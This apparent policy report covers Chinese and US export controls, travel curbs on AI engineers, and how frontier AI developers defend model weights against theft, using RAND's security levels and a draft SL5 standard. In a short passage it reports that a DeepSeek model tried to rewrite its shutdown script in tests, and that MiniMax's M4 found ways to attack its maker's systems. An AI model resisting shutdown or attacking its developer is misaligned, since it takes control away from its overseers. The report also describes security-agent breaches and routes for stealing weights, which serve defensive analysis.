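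China's commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies whose export is restricted or prohibited, and revise it as Chinese industries advance. In 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, they added technology for recommending content to users. In July 2025 they added several methods of making lithium batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* interprets this as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in those methods.

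### Travel limits

In May 2026, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). Officials reportedly decided whom to restrict based on strategic value rather than seniority or employer (Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*). The government had long held the passports of some academics and managers of state companies, but extending travel controls to private firms was new, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026).

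By September, some executives' spouses and children reportedly needed approval to travel too, even for short trips. Bloomberg cautioned, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that this was not a complete ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family. Outsiders know about this approval system only from unnamed sources.

Article 4 of a published regulation, in force since 15 September, gives central government departments a separate power to bar citizens from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives no maximum length for this ban, although two other bans in the same article last between six months and three years. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain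 how to challenge the decision, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that officials cannot use this power against people solely because of their job or employer. But they advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. For example, if a researcher explained a restricted training method to a friend over dinner in Singapore, the commerce ministry could treat that as an illegal export and stop the researcher's next trip.

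The regulation does not explain why people who have broken no rule would need approval. The Counter-Espionage Law might explain this, because it lets officials act on what a person could do abroad, but it is unclear whether they rely on that law. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's column, found no reported use of the new ban and no detailed rules for applying it by 6 November. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that China had given itself a "wide remit" and that outsiders would learn its limits only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). The travel curbs may also backfire, since Bloomberg's report suggested that ambitious engineers might now move abroad early in their careers.

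### Manus and the limits of moving abroad

Meta bought Manus, a Singapore-based AI agent start-up with Chinese founders, for about $2 billion in December 2025. China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January that it would look into the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reported that two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, had been unable to leave China since March. The new travel regulation took effect months later.

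On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it. The public order is one sentence with no explanation, as the law firm O'Melveny points out. The ban was probably the first publicly reported one on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under the 2021 security-review rules, according to the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*. Chinese law makes such decisions final, so Meta had no ordinary appeal.

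China ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus four months after the deal, when Manus staff had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices, according to Blockport's *China Orders Meta to Unwind $2B Manus Deal*. By September Manus was independent again under its founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)), but reversing the sale could not remove the knowledge Meta's engineers had already gained.

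O'Melveny concludes that a company cannot escape Chinese control by moving abroad if its founders, core technology or research still have links to China. Three unnamed people told Reuters that officials were investigating other AI start-ups that had moved (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). In June the government published stricter rules on overseas investment. The rules did not specify which kinds of deal the government would ban on security grounds, The Jerusalem Post reported, so founders have to guess how officials will view a sale.

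### Foreign hardware

A government that relies on foreign chips risks losing its supply, and may worry that the chips contain backdoors (hidden means of access). In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

Press reports describe stronger measures. According to Blockport, China has banned foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres and restricted some foreign security software since late 2025. Reuters had earlier reported the chip ban, citing unnamed sources. Such a ban also guarantees customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, so security may be only part of the reason for it.

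Chinese officials also reportedly asked companies whether China should stop foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

### Why guard the engineers but release the weights?

DeepSeek engineers may need permission to attend conferences abroad, even though anyone there can download the company's models. Travel restrictions can still protect secrets, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can keep its training data, code and failed experiments private. Engineers also know how to build the next model, and the published one will be out of date within months. Publishing the weights helps companies that are short of advanced chips win foreign users, because those users can run the models on their own hardware.

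The argument for open model weights weakens as models get better at hacking, since China's enemies can download them too. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

Reuters' sources said the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. One source said officials had also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence. In May, legal experts had proposed a three-level system, according to an official court journal. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review,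 and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China.

On 16 October the ministries published a draft revision of the export catalogue, with 23 new AI entries. The draft would forbid companies to export the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, or AI agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government affairs (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). It could also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and models with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

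Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reported that the draft exempts AI technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3's published weights would therefore probably remain available. A new model of the same size is not public until its developer releases it, so officials could argue that the release needs a licence. The draft also leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)). If the ministries adopt it in this form, developers may find it easier to sell foreigners access to a large model than to give away the weights. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thought Beijing was making clear that it could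 cut off its open models but was not doing so.

Companies have since become more cautious. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for a model's online use and the release of its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week earlier, the research organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent with them. Downloaded weights come without those safeguards, so it makes sense to approve their release separately.

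MiniMax went further with M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. The company said M4 had broken modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks, and had found ways to attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and plans to offer them only to selected research institutions in China (Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). Ma, writing for a state-run newspaper, presents this as responsible behaviour by companies. As with the American pause on code-breaking research, officials may have privately asked for the restrictions, but there is no public evidence that they did.

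### How Beijing answers accusations of theft

In September, China's commerce ministry rejected the American distillation accusations as groundless and accused Washington of a double standard. AFP reported that each country had recently accused the other of stealing its AI models' abilities. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security also accused the NSA of hacking China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time.

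The commerce ministry defends the draft export controls as a routine update that targets no country, and notes that other major economies have similar controls. The comparison is reasonable, since the United States restricts chip exports to China and briefly stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models.

### How different are the two systems?

The clearest difference between China and the United States is that a Chinese developer has a legal duty to cooperate with intelligence work, while an American one can refuse the NSA's help. American officials also have no general power to keep engineers in the country because of what they know. Both governments, however, can stop a company from sending a model abroad.

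Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) argues that the NSA's partnerships, though described as voluntary, reduce American developers' freedom to choose their partners and decide how to offer their technology. Chinese companies have some room to negotiate with their government. The ministries consulted them before drafting the export controls, invited public comments for a month and included an exemption that helps open-source developers.

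Neither China nor the United States is consistently more secretive. China put a size threshold for controlled models in a public draft, whereas the NSA's threshold is classified. But China gave no reasons for the Manus order, and its officials can impose a travel ban without telling the person why. Chinese sources also take greater risks than American ones when they speak to reporters, partly because of China's broad Counter-Espionage Law.

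Independent oversight is much weaker in China than in the United States. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, formally supervises the government, but the Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts and the security services. Chinese law lets people challenge some security decisions, but a court is unlikely to overrule the Ministry of State Security on a matter it considers important. In the United States, a judge blocked some of the government's measures against Anthropic within weeks, and another threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions. The gap is narrower when the US government only makes a private request to a company, because a judge then has no formal decision to review.

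## Would these programmes stop a determined state?

American agencies can make it slower and riskier for a foreign state to steal from an AI company, but they probably could not stop a capable state that made the theft a top priority. The attacker needs only one way in, and a warning usually helps a company close just one of them. Most of the protection has to come from the company itself, and no leading developer has shown that its defences would withstand such an opponent.

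### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for judging a developer's defences comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. The researchers interviewed 32 specialists, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government officials. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. The scale's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the defences a company needs against each class, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

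| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password; staff get only the access they need |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few copies of the weights; software that lets staff use them without copying them; joint approval for sensitive access |
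| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who enters; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

The limit on outgoing data works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If the only link out of the storage area carried one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to send two terabytes through it, and the defenders would have that long to notice. Some of the specialists thought this measure was very useful and easy to live with, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

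Even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection, because RAND's definition requires only that a system would plausibly defeat most of the strongest states' top-priority attacks. In 2024 RAND's researchers judged that no developer could reach SL5 yet, and that doing so "will likely require assistance from the national security community". The list of measures suggests that this is because a company can build a locked room, but can't search government files for an applicant's foreign contacts and may not know the techniques that states keep secret.

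The upper security levels are based on expert judgement, because most operations by the strongest states never become public. Some of the specialists thought the SL3 measures would hold off anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer that completed the whole SL4 list would have met a careful estimate of what it needs, but still would not know how well it would withstand a real attack.

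### Where do the developers stand?

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, with the release of Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 is the company's own standard and is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insider compromised by a state, according to the policy history it keeps online (Anthropic, 2026). Among state-compromised insiders, the previous version had excluded only those who were "highly sophisticated". The standard therefore does not aim to stop an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service, although the specialists RAND interviewed generally considered insiders a significant risk.

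In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, citing RAND's conclusion about SL5. The company said the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It now separates its own plans, which it intends to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. This is candid, but it also lets the company recommend more security than it has promised to provide.

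In goals published in October, Anthropic (2026) aims to protect its weights against "most attackers" and hopes to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. But it also thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, a foreign state would have most reason to steal such a model while the company was still strengthening its defences.

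Other developers have made different promises. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale and recommends security of about SL2 for models that could give serious help with hacking or weapons, rising to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's framework from the same year requires stronger security for more capable models but relies on its own list of controls. These documents set targets but don't show whether the companies have met them.

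Outsiders have little evidence of how secure leading developers are. There appears to be no public, independent audit that rates one on RAND's scale. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, but named no company and expected the practice to decline. Any developer that still allowed it would fall short of SL2.

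### What would it take to reach SL5?

The most detailed public plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the plan's first draft in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

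In this design, developers train and run their most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the internet. The weights sit in enclosures inside that network, each in a single building. Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed can run there. A physical limit on the connection's data rate stops anyone from copying the weights out quickly, even if every other defence fails. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives.

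That last rule could be a serious obstacle for developers, who often spread training over several sites. The computers at each site have to exchange updates constantly, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training might become impossible under their rules. They offer a speculative alternative in which couriers carry the updates between sites once a day.

Some of the equipment also falls short. The draft calls for AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical possession of the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depend on a separate processor for this protection, and makers of commercial chips generally do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to design and build, so an AI developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask its suppliers well in advance.

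Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet its own staff well enough. They propose five grades of private vetting, close monitoring, and a rule that nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas. They think companies may still need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. Staff vetting is the part of SL5 where agency help would be hardest to replace.

By August 2026 the outlook had improved for some sites that run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that builders could already make an SL5 facility for this purpose with proven technology, including devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. The facility would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials. It would not suit a laboratory that changes its code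 every day or a chatbot with millions of users.

Anthropic's experiment supports that distinction. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan for a small mock laboratory with isolated networks, tight limits on remote connections and matching physical security. In May 2026 the company's staff doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October they had built prototypes to measure how much such a network would slow their work, but had put little effort into the physical controls. The company now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", but has announced no such plan for its research as a whole.

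For training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate five-level scale, based mainly on limiting how many people know a whole idea. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. A company could therefore reach SL5 for its weights and still fail to protect the method for making its next model.

### Five ways in

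A simple calculation shows why a company has to improve its whole defence. Suppose a foreign service has five ways to steal a developer's weights, each with a 10 per cent chance of success in a year: hacking the developer's network, recruiting an employee, corrupting a supplier, entering a data centre, or exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

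If each of the five routes has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the outcome of one does not change the odds on the others, the chance that all five fail is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 41 per cent.

| Change to the defences | Calculation | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41% |
| Halve the risk on one route | 1 − (0.95 × 0.9⁴) | 38% |
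| Close one route completely | 1 − 0.9⁴ | 34% |
| Halve the risk on all five routes | 1 − 0.95⁵ | 23% |

An agency that taught the company to spot fake recruiters might halve the risk on one route, but that would reduce the total yearly risk by only about three percentage points. Halving the risk on every route would nearly halve the total, but the chance of at least one theft over three years would still be 54 per cent. To bring the yearly total down to 10 per cent, the company would have to cut the risk on each route to about 2 per cent.

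A specific warning can help much more than this suggests. If a spy already has a contractor's password, the chance of success on that route may be 80 per cent, which would raise the total to 87 per cent. A warning that let the company block the account and return the route to its usual 10 per cent would bring the total back to 41 per cent. Warnings therefore work well against an attack in progress but do much less about attacks that no agency has noticed.

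The assumption of independence is only partly realistic. RAND found that very different kinds of attack can often serve as separate paths to the weights, so better software does not make up for an unguarded door. But routes can share a weakness. An intruder who broke a single login system controlling the offices, servers and suppliers' accounts might open all five routes at once. In the extreme case, where the five routes always succeed or fail together, the total risk is 10 per cent instead of 41. The company would then gain far more by repairing the shared system than by working on any single route.

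Attackers also adapt, so halving one risk may raise another and leave the total almost unchanged. For example, a foreign service that finds the network harder to enter can spend more on recruiting employees. But defenders can make a thief get past several protections in a row. If a theft required both a recruited employee and a flaw in the storage software, and the thief had an independent 10 per cent chance of obtaining each, that route would succeed 1 per cent of the time. RAND therefore recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

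Anthropic made a similar choice in May 2026, when it postponed part of its work on extreme isolation so that the same staff could make many smaller improvements across the company. It explained that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link".

### Two breaches in the autumn of 2026

In October the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that the start-up's AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through other firms' software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian report based on The Washington Post's reporting.

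Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had seen limited internal information, but said the weights, source code and users' conversations were safe. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and blocked the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the importance of its findings for national security.

Both accounts can be accurate. The breach does not show that Cathedral could have taken a model, and the separation between office systems and weights may have worked as planned. But a start-up got this far in half a day, and a foreign intelligence service would have more people, more time and no reason to report what it found. Salaries and job offers could help its recruiters choose whom to approach, and messages between researchers may contain training methods. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, told reporters that connecting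 outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone.

The following month, hackers breached an unclassified system that served both the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), as *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) confirmed. The system searches public and commercial information for useful intelligence. A CIA official said the problem "has been resolved" and had not affected classified systems, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). An unnamed source gave the same account in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

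Officials have not published enough to show who the hackers were or how much they took. If the officials' account is right, isolation protected the most important secrets while a more connected system was breached. Isolation could protect an AI developer's weights in the same way. The breach also shows that an agency can give good security advice and still lose data, so a developer that hands the government its test results or a copy of its model should ask exactly which system will hold them.

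### What does tighter security cost?

Researchers at an AI company try many small changes to their code, often seeing results within hours. The SL5 draft would bar anyone from running new code beside the weights until the company had tested and signed it. If that took a day, a researcher who now tries five ideas a day might try only one. No developer has published a measurement of the slowdown, though Anthropic's prototypes should help to provide one. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would damage productivity and company culture.

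They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can ease the conflict by letting employees use a model without being able to copy its files, which is all most of them need.

Foreign employees could bear much of the burden. The private vetting in the SL5 draft does not have to exclude them, because a company could judge each person individually. But if developers adopted government clearances to meet the highest standard, most non-citizens would lose access to the most sensitive work.

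Outside safety researchers would lose access too. Some of their most useful work involves looking inside a model, for example to check whether it is hiding its reasons for an answer. Thiergart and colleagues would allow such work only inside the guarded enclosures. A university team without approved staff would have to rely on the model's answers or what the developer chose to report. Mistakes and dangerous behaviour could then go unnoticed for longer.

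Developers could ease this problem by letting vetted outsiders work inside the secure area. Anthropic has committed to hosting independent evaluators and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on who should pay for them and how to protect their independence. Evaluators are less independent if the company can revoke their access for criticising it. A small vetted group would also be a poor substitute for a large research community whose members can repeat one another's experiments.

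### Is it worth guarding weights if rivals are close behind?

Critics can object that these protections guard something that soon loses its value, since the best open models trail closed ones by only months in hacking ability. In September 2026 Anthropic again named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the laboratories it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A company that spends billions on isolated buildings may be protecting only a six-month lead while a rival copies its model through the company's public service.

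This objection is fairly strong for a model already on sale. It is much weaker for one that the developer keeps to itself, since outsiders cannot train on its answers. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to do research inside the company instead of serving customers. A thief who took one would gain the developer's current research tool and might use it to close the remaining gap.

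A few months can also matter a great deal. When Anthropic held back Mythos, the organisations with early access gained time to repair their software. If a state had stolen the model at the start, it would have taken that advantage away.

Many possible thieves are far behind the leading developers. RAND cites estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million training GPT-4 and Google spent nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra. The same report put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Those figures are from 2024, but the gap explains why a smaller state or criminal group that could never train a frontier model might still be able to use a stolen one. Sabotage also remains a threat, however close rivals are.

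The objection is a good reason to protect selectively. A developer gains little from applying SL5 to a model that competitors will match within months, and much more from guarding unreleased models with dangerous abilities and the systems that build the next models.

### Voluntary help, binding standards or government facilities?

Voluntary help is the quickest option, because an agency can warn a company without waiting for a new law or building. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the American research organisation CSIS, recommends designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more threat intelligence and faster help after an attack. But voluntary help lets each company decide how much security to buy. A developer that spends heavily on isolation may fall behind a competitor that does not, so even a company that wants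 better defences has a reason to wait.

Binding standards would remove some of that pressure by imposing the cost on every developer. They could also reach the companies least interested in advice. SL3 would be a reasonable minimum for the largest developers, because its measures are mostly available now and the specialists disagreed only about details. It would block many insiders and criminals and force a state to use more expensive methods, but it would not stop a leading intelligence service.

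Making SL5 compulsory now would be premature. The draft standard has gaps, the best chips do not yet meet it, and nobody knows how well researchers could work under it. A company might also pass an inspection by completing a checklist while leaving a serious weakness that was not on the list. Any standard would therefore need regular tests in which skilled attackers try to steal a harmless file that stands in for the weights.

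Government-run facilities would come closest to SL5. Officials could use clearances, armed guards and classified knowledge of foreign techniques. The government already has some experience of this kind, since the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its own supercomputer, according to CSIS. A facility like the one RAND describes looks practical for running a few finished models with dangerous abilities.

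Moving whole companies into such facilities would be far more disruptive. Many employees could not enter, research would slow, and the government would gain close control of a commercial technology. It might not be safer at first. CSIS warns that partnerships between AI companies and national laboratories connect many organisations with uneven security, which gives hackers more places to break in. A foreign service trying to steal only a company's secrets might also appear to be spying on nuclear weapons, and the United States could respond much more forcefully than it would to an ordinary theft.

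Warnings can help every developer immediately, making SL3 compulsory could protect ordinary frontier models, and government-supported facilities could hold the few models whose theft would be most dangerous. The decision on these facilities has to come first because, if Thiergart and colleagues are right about how long construction and chip design take, someone has to start paying for them years before anyone knows which models will need them.
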